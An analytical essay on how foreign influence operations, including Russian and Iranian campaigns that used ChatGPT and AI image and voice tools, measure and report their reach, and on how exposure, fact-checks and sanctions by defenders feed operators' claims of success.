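The Russian operation that OpenAI called Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. Investigators could compare the operators' claims in the reports with news stories and public posts. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the claims "cannot be taken at face value".

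*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes a hoax in Peru in May 2026. The operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and had told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. They also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press.

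OpenAI found matching stories in both countries. Huo reported that the Peruvian outlet Extra had covered one such event at a school, and that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to a Polish article about it. The politician suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. This is good evidence that the story travelled from Peru to Polish politics. The published accounts cite the operators' own reports for the claim that a Russian email started it.

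The operators had more than one success. Johnson describes a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on it in March 2026. The group also spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

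OpenAI found other claims to be false. The operators sometimes exaggerated their results or took credit for events they had no part in. Their claims about Argentina are harder to judge. They took credit for an invented story that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Earlier investigations had linked both to Politology, a Russian network descended from the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations. According to Lautman, OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or were taking credit for its work.

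They also ran the Social Research Center, the fake research organisation for which they had recruited unwitting staff in Latin America. They controlled it through an invented leader, Mia Clark, and discussed its wages, hiring and firing in their reports. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research. It called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted, but as with the Burke Institute, that complexity doesn't show that anyone read its articles.

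### Why the Iranian campaign got two ratings

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. The articles carried the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reported that the articles OpenAI identified dated from July 2025 to October 2026, and that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

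That number is the outlet's potential audience, not how many people read the articles, and Johnson noted that they often attracted few comments or reactions. The total of almost 100 includes articles that one outlet republished from another. Not every placement required fooling an editor, since one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Other articles did get past editors. Huo cites an NBC News finding that Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers.

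OpenAI put the operation's articles in Category Four and its English and Persian social media comments in Category Two. It thought the work resembled a commercial firm's campaign for hire. Such a firm could show a client only the higher rating, but OpenAI's report makes clear how poorly the comments did. OpenAI gave Dark Clark a single rating of Category Five, although much of what it did probably fell well short of that.

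### Did the denials raise the rating?

If investigators count responses like the fact-checks in Ecuador and the official denial in Bolivia as proof of reach, defenders can raise an operation's rating on the scale just by correcting its claims.

Checks and denials of the other claims probably did not cause the Category Five rating. Huo reported that OpenAI considered the Peruvian hoax the widest-reaching operation it had come across because the hoax drew a public response from a political figure. That reason closely matches Nimmo's definition of Category Five, since the Polish politician took up the theme that the operators wanted to spread.

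But the responses did affect how successful people thought the operation was. Antoniuk, summarising OpenAI's report, wrote that some of the claims had spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and denials. Johnson explained that authorities tend to issue denials when a story becomes so big that they have no choice.

Claims that are publicly denied have not always spread widely. A government facing street protests has good reason to deny a rumour about the water supply before many people have heard it. Fact-checkers may also choose a claim because it is dangerous rather than because it is popular. A denial shows that somebody in authority knew about a claim and took it seriously, but it doesn't show how far the claim had already spread.

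Nimmo's scale doesn't deal well with corrections that spread a claim. A fact-check doesn't meet the test for Category Four, because it doesn't carry the claim uncritically. A president who denies a rumour on national television may therefore introduce it to millions of people without changing the operation's category. If an investigator treats the denial as breakout instead, the category rises because of something a defender did. Investigators could reduce the problem by reporting how far a claim had spread before the first correction and listing corrections separately from endorsements.

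The Peruvian case is also difficult because the scale works best when material spreads first and has consequences later. Category Six covers operations that have effects outside the conversation, and a school event is such an effect. But the event came at the start, when a forged email had reached only a few schools, and the press coverage followed.

### Do most operations fail?

Most AI-assisted operations that defenders catch seem to reach few people. OpenAI rarely puts a campaign above Category Two, and 46 of the 49 networks that Appel and colleagues studied together accounted for less than a third of the people reached. Someone who argues that the public hears too much about influence operations can cite both results.

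However, the sample may make operators look less capable than they are. Careless operators are easier to catch, and OpenAI sees only operators who use its models. Some campaigns may also have low ratings partly because a defender stopped them early.

Storm-1516 is the best evidence that AI-assisted operations can reach far. Its operators repeatedly got thousands of strangers to discuss things that had never happened, and they were still introducing new stories in late 2026. They could fail often because inventing a story takes little effort and one popular story can dominate a week's discussion. Judging them by the typical fake account would have badly underestimated their reach, but applying their 7.5% to every network in a threat report would exaggerate the reach of most operators and give them undeserved publicity.

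## Why do operators count exposure as success?

An influence operation can be profitable for its operator even if it changes nobody's mind. The sponsor can't directly see whether people in another country now think differently, so it judges the operator by what it can see, such as clicks, headlines, sanctions and angry speeches by foreign politicians. Defenders and journalists supply many of these when they expose an operation.

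Even a rich sponsor would struggle to measure a campaign's effects. It can buy software that tracks how a story spreads between websites and accounts, but such tools don't measure the story's effects, a limitation discussed in SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026). Opinion polls come closer. Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in President Vladimir Putin's administration, wanted a campaign in Germany to raise support for Russia by 10 per cent within three months, according to *Russian Interference in Israel's Internal Affairs*, a study by the Israeli think tank JISS. A poll might detect such a change, but it couldn't show whether the campaign, the price of gas or news from the war in Ukraine had caused it.

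### A campaign that persuades nobody

Suppose the foreign government in the container port example pays its marketing firm $300,000 for six months' work in a country of 4 million adults. In polls of 1,000 people, 54% support the port at the start and 53% at the end. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the fall could easily be due to chance, and in fact the campaign has persuaded nobody.

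In the fifth month, a platform removes the firm's accounts and publishes a threat report. Twenty-five news outlets cover it, and the transport minister condemns the plot in parliament. The firm's final report to its sponsor contains only true statements. It opens with the headlines and the minister's speech, and then mentions that support for the port has fallen in the polls.

Now suppose a rival firm runs a similar campaign in a neighbouring country of the same size. Nobody notices the campaign, and it persuades 20,000 people, or half a percent of the adult population. The sponsor would have to poll about 77,000 people before the campaign and another 77,000 afterwards just to reduce the margin of error on the change to half a percentage point. The rival can offer only view counts, so the sponsor gives the next contract to the first firm, even though it persuaded nobody.

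The sponsor's choice makes some sense. The threat report is evidence that the firm did some work for its fee, and it comes from people who had no wish to help the firm. The official who hired the firm may also have a superior to impress, and foreign headlines are easy to pass on.

But how much exposure hurts the sponsor depends on its aim, as it does with perception hacking. Exposure hurts a government that only wanted to stop the port, but one that wanted to divide or frighten the country loses much less and may even like the publicity.

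### Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency

The best evidence that a real firm reported its exposure in this way concerns the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that had mostly worked on Russian elections. In 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it began a campaign in Europe with the technology company Structura. Western researchers named the campaign Doppelganger. The Presidential Administration finances and controls the SDA's foreign campaigns, and Kiriyenko has to approve the major ones, according to an EU decision described by The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet.

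Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, explained how the Doppelganger operation worked in a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). The operators copied the website of a real news outlet, such as *The Washington Post* or the German tabloid *Bild*, and put the copy at a similar web address with a different ending. They planted one false or slanted story there. The copy's other links led to the real outlet, so a reader who clicked around would find nothing odd. The operators then linked to the planted story in social media comments.

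Soviet forgers also copied news outlets during the Cold War, but they mostly tried to fool journalists, because a newspaper that printed a forged document as real would deliver it to a huge audience. Rid thought the SDA had stopped trying to fool journalists. It copied news organisations instead, and its own posts reached very few people by comparison, so it got mass coverage mainly when journalists reported that the sites were fake.

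Researchers at EU DisinfoLab, a group based in Brussels, identified the Doppelganger campaign in 2022, and Meta linked it to the SDA and Structura that September. The EU sanctioned the SDA in July 2023, and the US Treasury followed in March 2024. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that the campaign had used and published some of the operators' own meeting notes and project proposals. Britain imposed sanctions the next month. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* keeps a public timeline of the many exposures.

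None of this stopped the firm, and Facebook continued to sell it advertising. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) estimated that Meta earned about $330,000 from Doppelganger advertisements in the EU between August 2023 and October 2024, after the EU had sanctioned the SDA.

### What the firm kept in its files

In August 2024, an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the SDA's internal files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi. Most of the files have intact metadata, and the leak overlaps with the documents in the US case, which is good evidence that the files are genuine. But they may not be a fair sample of the firm's records. Rid noticed that someone seemed to have removed information about American targets, and speculated that the source might have been an intelligence agency.

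The files include figures that the firm could have used without help from defenders. Bouchaud and colleagues examined 480 screenshots of its Facebook advertising accounts from May to July 2022. The advertisements had appeared on users' screens at least 15.2 million times and produced at least 74,000 clicks, or about one click for every 200 appearances. These figures would help someone buying advertisements, but they would not convince a Kremlin official that the West was afraid.

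Press coverage was more impressive, and the firm collected a lot of it. Of its little over 100 employees, 20 to 25 worked in teams that monitored foreign media and social networks. One spreadsheet that Rid examined listed 163 press reports about the firm's work. Other files contained translated extracts from articles, sometimes with the newspapers' logos redrawn in Russian. In some of its own reports, the firm boasted about its exposure before giving any figures for its activities. It also made a promotional video for the Presidential Administration that mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger in its first sentence.

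Minutes of the firm's meetings show how this became routine. In June 2023, managers assigned Doppelganger to the monitoring team. Bouchaud and colleagues found that by September, the team was collecting the most significant foreign references to the campaign for a report on the firm's activities.

The firm also used defenders' statistics to measure its own success. In an undated note, its staff started with Meta's figures for posts containing misinformation in the first half of 2023, which were 7.4 million in France, 7 million in Italy, 6.8 million in Germany and 6.1 million in Spain. Meta didn't say how many of these posts came from the firm's project, so the staff chose one fact-checking organisation in each country, went through everything it had published between January and September, and calculated what percentage concerned the SDA's material. They concluded that the campaign had succeeded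 in France and Germany and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

The percentage depended on what the fact-checkers chose to check. If a French fact-checker assigned two more people to Russian propaganda, the percentage would rise even if the SDA had published nothing new and nobody had believed what it published before. The firm's staff had measured defenders' attention and presented it as the reach of their own work. The recommendation was also for more of the work that the firm sold.

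The firm's other claims were no more reliable. In its records, it took credit for a meme about Zelenskyy that Elon Musk had shared and other users had reshared 86,000 times, according to FinChannel. In another internal report, described by VSquare, it claimed that its bots had produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. This is about 280,000 a day, far too many for a staff of 100 to have typed. But the comment logs that Rid studied had the mistakes and irregular timing of people working by hand. The firm may have logged the bots' comments separately, or it may have inflated the total. Rid found the firm so careless about evidence that he would not accept its claim to have done something as proof that it had.

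The most detailed study of the leak is *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, by Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) of Lund University in Sweden. They used more than 3,000 of the documents to assess what the firm could do. They found that Doppelganger was only one of its techniques for delivering propaganda, and that some Western analysts had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also concluded that countermeasures had not worked as intended, because the SDA had exploited them to strengthen its position. They summarised the firm's outlook in a passage quoted in onepercentrule's *Weapons of Mass Confusion*: "Being factchecked, debunked, denounced, is success."

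### Did exposure bring the firm more money?

The essay that quotes this passage also claims that the more people condemned the SDA, the more money it received from the Kremlin. The evidence for this is much weaker. The documents are good evidence that the firm advertised its exposure to its funders, but they don't establish that the funders were impressed, or that they would have paid less if Western newspapers had ignored the firm.

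JISS found a more direct link to money in the operators' sales pitch. The Russian companies cited bad press and Western legal action, including action by Israel's security service, as a reason for the Kremlin to invest more. To show that the pitch worked, researchers would need evidence that a budget rose after an exposure and some sign that the exposure was the reason, such as a message in which an official cited the coverage when approving the money.

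The firm's growth doesn't settle the question either. It began a campaign in Ukraine in January 2023 and another in Israel that April, after its first exposures, but the Kremlin had other reasons to want both. Russia was at war with Ukraine, and JISS argues that the Kremlin saw Israel's political crisis as an opportunity. Kiriyenko's subordinates also knew the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, from his work in Russian politics. With those connections and a war under way, the firm might have kept its funding without any foreign press coverage.

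Bouchaud and colleagues thought the team probably did some of this monitoring to show off the firm's impact and to learn which of its tactics researchers had discovered. A list of 163 articles would be useful for either purpose, but the redrawn logos and the promotional video are harder to explain as research. Many of the files have no date or named recipient, and Rid acknowledged that he had to infer their purpose. He reasoned that because the firm didn't publish these reports, it must have prepared them to impress its funders.

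Rid argued that exposure had pleased the firm and also made its campaign stronger. To explain why a weak operator would need exposure, he imagined the 2016 US election if nobody had ever exposed either the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, or the Russian military intelligence officers who stole and leaked Democratic Party emails. The officers could still have proved their success by pointing to months of news stories about the emails, but the troll farm would have had only its engagement figures, which were not very impressive. The SDA was in much the same position as the troll farm, so Western alarm was among the best results it could report.

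The argument convincingly explains the firm's incentives. Its claim about the firm's effect on the public depends on counting fear of the SDA as part of that effect, as Rid does. Someone who counted only changes of opinion about Ukraine would reach a different conclusion about how much the exposure had helped the firm.

If the firm was exaggerating, it was misleading the Kremlin too. In "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", his article on the leak, Rid compared the SDA with Cold War officers who overstated how clearly they could measure their results, and later admitted that they had done so to win money and promotions. A sponsor that believes such reports may expand a useless campaign instead of paying for something more dangerous. Flattering coverage could therefore help the target country a little. It could also keep an operation running long enough to improve, with the public exposed to it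 in the meantime.

Not everyone thinks the firm's reports were mostly bluster. Olga Lautman, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, discussed a leaked email in which a Russian executive said that public opinion in the target countries was "gradually moving" against support for Ukraine. She allowed that the remark might be self-serving but thought it contained some truth. She may well be right, but opinion can also shift because a war is long and expensive, and the executive had good reason to take credit for any shift.

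### What the 2026 leak adds

A second leak, which reporters described in May 2026, shows more about the sponsor. In the Bloomberg story *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) counted 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026. Some are screenshots of chats that appear to come from the account of Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. According to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), she seems to have handled funding and, at least once, waited for Kiriyenko's approval.

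The operations in these files include vandalism as well as propaganda. In September 2025, a group of men left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and Islamic cultural centres in and around Paris. An internal report on the operation ends with a long list of news articles in French, English and Russian, and its writer boasted that the operation had "received wide coverage in world media outlets". In another operation, vandals in Germany filled the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with foam and left stickers meant to implicate the Green Party. A person using the name "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations, sent Zakharova a link to an article and wrote, "Deutsche Welle is writing about us". gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* reports that the article was about the arrest of suspects, so the sender was presenting news of people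 getting caught as good news.

Unlike the cloned websites, these operations relied on press coverage to reach their audience. The vandals wanted Muslims, Jews and other French people to fear and blame each other, and most of those people could only learn about the pigs' heads from the news. But an article that exposes a fake copy of *Bild* warns readers not to trust the copy. An operator can put both kinds of article in the same folder, but only articles like those about the pigs' heads are evidence that an operation worked as planned.

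The leak also contains reports on two false stories about luxury homes. In one, Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in Marseille, and in the other, Zelenskyy had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai. The writers claimed more than 10 million views for the first story and 86 million for the second. They also recorded the fact-checks, and gnidaproject noticed that they paid special attention to how many people the fact-checks had reached. They listed 17 to 19 "counterparties" that had spread the stories and accounted for millions of the views. A sponsor reading the totals would have to work out how much of the audience came from the operators' own partners and how much from people learning that the story was false.

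The SDA may not have written these reports. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the apartment story to the firm, while gnidaproject attributes both reports to Storm-1516, the operation whose invented stories the Clemson researchers measured. Many of the files have no clear author. If gnidaproject is right, counting debunks extended beyond one boastful company. That makes it more likely that the officials receiving the reports wanted these counts, or at least tolerated them.

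*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider based on hacked correspondence, describes another example, a folder that the SDA's staff compiled for the Presidential Administration. The folder, called "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group", contained reposts of the false story about Zelenskyy's yachts alongside attempts to debunk it. Several U.S. Republican politicians had repeated the story, so the firm had a real success to report if it was responsible. But the Clemson researchers attributed that story to Storm-1516 too, so the SDA may have been reporting shared work or taking credit for someone else's. Lyndell judged that the team had so far failed more often than it had succeeded.

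One leaked message suggests that the Kremlin may have wanted the publicity for its own sake. Its author wrote that the more Russia took part in influence campaigns around the world, the stronger its image as a global power would be. JISS had similarly concluded that the campaign in Israel was probably meant to show that Moscow could do harm. If the sponsor wants a reputation for meddling, an operator can honestly report its exposure as success, because exposure delivers part of what the sponsor ordered.

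However, the sponsor did not welcome every kind of exposure. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova prepared hostile questions for Gambashidze and for Nikolai Tupikin, the head of Structura. She wanted to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings and how a foreign intelligence agency had "easily penetrated" the company's network. She asked both men whether they worked for foreign intelligence. By June 2025, someone was sending her updates on how often Gambashidze came to the office, and Laine and colleagues thought he might be under surveillance.

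The Kremlin learned from a newspaper article about Doppelganger that its contractor was famous, but the leak showed that the contractor could not keep a secret. Rid had guessed in October 2024 that the leak would embarrass the SDA in front of its funders, and the questions suggest he was right. But the firm evidently kept some of its work. The leaked plans for 2026 include eight new projects, and The Insider reported that the EU sanctioned 24 of the firm's employees in November 2026.

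### How defenders have answered

Pamment and Tsurtsumia directed some of their criticism at the "counter-FIMI community", the researchers, officials and organisations that work against operations like Doppelganger. FIMI, or foreign information manipulation and interference, is the EU's term for such operations. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which belongs to that community, published the report jointly with the university. In its preface, the agency welcomed the self-examination but said it did not necessarily share the report's suggestions.

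Defenders already had doubts a year before the Lund report, when EU DisinfoLab (2024) acknowledged that the campaign had survived sanctions and legal action, and asked whether the responses justified their cost. In January 2026, EU DisinfoLab (2026) and its partners recommended stronger evidence for sanctions, better coordination and more attention to the structures that support these networks. The paper implies that defenders should make exposure more damaging for the operator, which is an answer to the Lund researchers, though not a direct reply.

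The leaked minutes give this position some support. In June 2024, the SDA's staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though they could still find loopholes in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed replacing links to cloned sites with pictures, and mixing political messages with harmless material such as cat videos. They treated these restrictions as a problem but took pride in press coverage, which suggests that blocking their advertisements hurt the SDA more than describing them did.

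Rid also thought that defenders should keep exposing operations. He thought exposure helped most when it took away an operator's infrastructure, and least when it only told people how powerful the operator was. In July 2023, Israel demanded that Russia suspend its campaign, and Russia ignored the demand. JISS, a think tank, warned that if a government complains without imposing any penalty, Moscow may take the complaint as confirmation that the campaign is hurting its target.

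But the two kinds of exposure are hard to separate in practice. Investigators usually have to describe an operation publicly before a government can justify sanctions or a platform can explain a removal. Sanctions harm the SDA, but it could also present them as evidence of its importance.

### Powers that nobody can check

Operators also advertise abilities, which are even harder to check than results. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (June 2025) gives possible examples from a small group of ChatGPT users who wrote in Chinese and worked mainly during business hours in mainland China. They claimed to represent three organisations, including a news outlet called Focus Lens News and a Turkish consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group, but elsewhere described these organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. They used ChatGPT to translate offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews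 about US economic policy, and to pay for classified documents.

Some of what the operators wrote resembled marketing material for influence operations. They claimed to use machine learning, language analysis and automated data collection to find influential people and topics on social media. OpenAI could not verify these claims. It did not identify a client or establish that the operators were a commercial firm, so the material might have been a sales brochure, an internal proposal or part of the cover story.

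The operation's visible results were modest, and OpenAI put its public part at the low end of Category Two. The X account for Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but it dated from 2014, when it posted for three days under another name and then went silent until 2024. OpenAI considered this typical of a stolen account, so many of the followers had probably never chosen to follow Focus Lens News. A client who saw only the follower count could not easily know that.

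A client would have even more trouble checking the software. The claims are plausible because data collection and language analysis are ordinary commercial techniques, but a demonstration would show only that the system could produce a list of names, not that approaching those people changed anyone's mind. The Turkish company with the election-manipulation platform had the same advantage over its customers because it controlled the dashboards that displayed its results.

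OpenAI attributed to the operators the claim that the group used machine learning to identify influential people. It said that it could not verify the claim and reported the weak engagement in the same account, so the account would make a poor advertisement. If OpenAI had stated the claim as fact, a salesman could have quoted it to a client.

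## How do operators use up the time of fact-checkers?

The Social Design Agency's staff waited for fact-checkers to write about their work and then counted the results. The people behind another Russian operation ask fact-checkers to check the fake videos and pictures they have made. Since at least August 2023, they have posed as concerned citizens and emailed links to these fakes to newsrooms across Europe, with subject lines such as "Please check" and "Bedbug news".

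The operation has several names because different investigators found different parts of it. In January 2024, the news agency AFP and an activist group called Antibot4Navalny described accounts on X that pressed false stories on journalists. They called the campaign Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. The Finnish software company CheckFirst and the nonprofit Reset Tech then discovered the emails and chose the name Operation Overload. Microsoft calls it Storm-1679. Some researchers suspect that the Social Design Agency is involved, partly because the operation uses similar tactics and distribution networks, but EU DisinfoLab considers the connection unresolved.

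### From a fake to an inbox

*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), the first full report on the emails, describes how the operators spread a story. They post several fakes about it on Russian-language Telegram channels, and pro-Kremlin websites then publish them. Next, accounts on X post the fakes in replies to news organisations and ask them to verify the story. Finally, the operators send the emails, which link to the earlier posts.

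By the time a fact-checker receives an email about some anti-Ukrainian graffiti, there may also be a photograph of it on Telegram, a video about it with a broadcaster's logo and an article on a news site. The same operators arranged all of it, but the fact-checker could reasonably conclude that the story is spreading and needs an answer. The researchers called this tactic "content amalgamation".

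Fake engagement makes a rumour look more widely seen than it is. In 2026, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, saw one of the operation's posts on X go from nine views to 114,600 within minutes. Another, from an account with two followers, had 110,200 views and no comments. Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, concluded that the operation's engagement was largely inauthentic. EBU Spotlight reported the same judgement from Julia Smirnova of CeMAS, a German research centre. Fact-checkers often have to choose which rumours to investigate, and one who chose by view count would pick these posts.

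The emails themselves are easier to recognise. They come from Gmail accounts whose addresses often combine a first name, a surname and a number. They arrive from Monday to Friday, and they stopped over the Ascension Day weekend in May 2024, when many Europeans were on holiday. Emails from genuinely concerned citizens would presumably arrive on weekends too.

### Wasting time and getting published

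Atanasova and colleagues thought the operators wanted both to exhaust fact-checkers and to reach more people through the fact-checkers' articles. Recorded Future's *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024) treats these as separate aims and adds that the operators try to reach the public directly through networks of bots.

Exhausted fact-checkers may miss other false stories. An accurate debunk, like an official denial, can also introduce a story to people who would never have seen it on an obscure Telegram channel. Some of them may remember the accusation better than the correction.

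One email exchange provides direct evidence that the operators want publicity. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with an assessment of its claims. The sender replied respectfully, expressed trust in the outlet's judgement and asked whether its work could be "seen by as many people as possible". The sender is unlikely to have asked for this if they feared a debunk.

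The evidence that the operators want to exhaust fact-checkers is less direct. Researchers infer this motive from the number of requests and the choice of recipients, but an operator who only wanted fact-checkers to publish debunks would write to the same people just as often. The operation's best-known name therefore describes a plausible motive that nobody has confirmed from the operators' own words. The requests take up fact-checkers' time whatever the purpose.

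If a newsroom's staff spend a day checking a fake and then decide not to write about it, they deny the operators publicity but still lose the day. Publishing a quick debunk takes less time but gives the story an audience. The staff avoid both problems only if they recognise the operators' email before they start work.

CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the first report, counted more than 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the fakes, and concluded that the operators had achieved their goals in the first months. Recorded Future cited the same number as a sign of moderate success. The number is good evidence that the operators got publicity, but it doesn't show that fact-checkers were too busy to do other work.

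### How many emails were there?

The most quoted figure from the first report is more than 800 targeted organisations, which fake accounts had contacted on X in nearly 2,400 posts. The researchers had only 221 emails, from 20 organisations that agreed to share them, and most of those organisations had received identical messages. The operators certainly sent more emails than that, but it would be wrong to say that they flooded the inboxes of 800 newsrooms.

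In 2025, CheckFirst announced that it and Reset Tech had recorded over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's article for WIRED, reported from the same research that the operators had sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients.

The two email figures are compatible. Dividing 170,000 by 240 gives about 708 emails per recipient, very close to the number the researchers had recorded, so the estimate looks like an upper limit that assumes every recipient got every message. If the typical recipient got half of them, the total would be about 85,000. Even at the upper limit, a newsroom would have received about four emails per working day over the eight months. That is a nuisance, and a serious one if somebody investigates all four, but much less alarming than the total of 170,000.

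The newest figures count videos and posts on X rather than emails, so they can't show whether newsrooms were receiving more or fewer emails than in 2025. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*, a CeMAS analysis by Smirnova and Meyer (2026), found 141 different videos between June 30 and August 28 about that September's German state and local elections. Maristany de las Casas found 269 posts on X about the same elections, published on 21 days between June 24 and September 1. The two counts don't conflict, because several posts can carry the same video.

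### What AI changed

The operators made many more fakes once they began relying on AI. Gilbert reported 230 different pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 in the eight months from September 2024, an increase from about 19 a month to about 73. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367. Researchers concluded that the operators had made most of the later material with AI and that free consumer tools had driven the increase. Better monitoring may explain part of the nearly fourfold rise in monthly output, but probably not all of it.

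The operators used ordinary tools. The researchers traced several images of supposed Muslim rioters in Berlin and Paris to Flux AI, a commercial image generator. The operators also cloned voices. They took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, discussing a prize she had won, and replaced her words with a call for Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. They did not use AI to write the emails, which were short and repetitive.

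A cloned voice is easy to add and makes a fake harder to dismiss. The fact-checker has to find the original footage or contact the person in it, which gives the operators time to make another video. But the operators have not used the time they saved to make their work much more careful. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) describes a simpler operation in spring 2025. English posts rose from 69% to 96% of the total in one quarter, and fakes that impersonated individuals, which take more work to make, fell to 7%.

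High output also gives the operators more chances for a fake to spread widely. In early 2025, ISD identified 135 pieces of the operation's content, most of which got little attention. One video falsely claimed that the US aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. Accounts with no connection to the operation reposted it, and it reached millions of people even though fact-checkers had debunked it. Joseph Bodnar, a senior manager at ISD, said that if one video in a hundred gained traction, the operation would have achieved its goal. Although fact-checkers could have safely ignored most of the fakes, ignoring this one would have been a serious mistake.

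### Minutes to make, hours to check

Newsrooms can spend much more time checking a fake than an operator spends making and sending it. Suppose the firm fighting the container port makes a fake news video about poisoned fish and emails it to 40 newsrooms. Editing the video by hand and sending it takes two hours. Ten newsrooms decide to check it, and each spends three hours finding the original footage, calling the broadcaster whose logo appears in it and writing an article. They spend 30 hours in total, or 15 minutes for each minute of the firm's time.

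With AI, the firm needs only 25 minutes. The newsrooms' work hasn't changed, so they now spend 72 minutes for every minute the firm spends. The table shows what happens if the newsrooms cooperate.

| What happens to the fake | Firm's time | Newsrooms' time | Newsroom minutes per firm minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm edits it by hand, and ten newsrooms check it separately | 120 minutes | 1,800 minutes | 15 |
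| The firm uses AI, and ten newsrooms check it separately | 25 minutes | 1,800 minutes | 72 |
| The firm uses AI, and one newsroom checks it and sends the result to nine others, which spend ten minutes each reading it | 25 minutes | 270 minutes | 11 |
| The firm uses AI, and all 40 newsrooms recognise the campaign and delete the email within a minute | 25 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.6 |

Someone has to investigate a campaign before newsrooms can recognise its fakes. If the investigation takes 400 hours and then saves the newsrooms about 29 hours on each fake, it will have saved more time than it took after 14 fakes. If the operator responds by making more fakes, the newsrooms save even more time. This is a weakness of mass production, since the fakes have to resemble each other to be cheap to produce, and people can recognise them by that resemblance.

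The same assumption of three hours per check gives a rough estimate of how much of fact-checkers' time the real operation took up at first. The 250 published debunks would have taken 750 hours, or about half of one full-time worker's hours over nine months. At ten hours each, they would have occupied fewer than two full-time workers. Either amount of time is small for an international profession, but neither includes the checks that ended without an article, which could easily have taken longer in total.

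The burden was also uneven. Recorded Future noted that fact-checkers in Eastern Europe, particularly Ukraine, published the most debunks, and that there were concerns about how well outlets were working together. Losing one person for a week matters much more to an office of five than to a national broadcaster. Recorded Future also warned that urgent investigations might be delayed or overlooked. That would be the most serious harm and the hardest to demonstrate, because someone would have to find a story that a newsroom missed while it was checking a fake.

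### What did Doppelganger cost defenders?

In a study for EU DisinfoLab, Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024) examined whether the responses to Doppelganger, the campaign of cloned news websites, had been cost-effective. They judged the responses by five criteria: how well defenders understood the threat, how much the responses reduced the operators' capabilities, whether they prompted further action, whether they established who was responsible, and whether they deterred the operators. They did not estimate the money or working hours spent on the responses.

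Analysts understood the campaign well and knew who ran it, but nobody had deterred the operators. Takedowns and sanctions had only slowed them, and some measures had even led them to create new websites and disguises faster. Miguel and colleagues concluded that every exposure placed a significant burden on organisations with limited budgets, including staff time, legal fees and risks to researchers' safety.

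This is a useful way to compare responses, but it can't show whether a response was worth the time it took. Miguel Serrano and Sessa describe a more detailed framework, with indicators such as how many people in the field a response informs, and how often. An evaluation would need to compare those figures with the hours defenders spent.

Legal action shows the imbalance most clearly. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* brought a case in September 2022 to take over one web address that imitated its own, and got the address in November. PGI, a British security company, wrote that defenders had blocked about a thousand of the campaign's domains and that the operators had another thousand ready. Miguel and colleagues still thought the most effective way to deal with impersonation was to work with the registries that manage web addresses. That makes sense if a registry can act against many addresses without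 a separate legal case for each.

PGI argued that the operation's real effect was to take up defenders' time. It said the cloned sites attracted little traffic, but every company in the field had spent months writing about "the same damn campaign" and reaching the same conclusions. Figures from Bavarian intelligence, republished by EU DisinfoLab, support the claim about low traffic. On two of the operation's servers, 7,983 separate campaigns produced 828,842 clicks between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 104 each.

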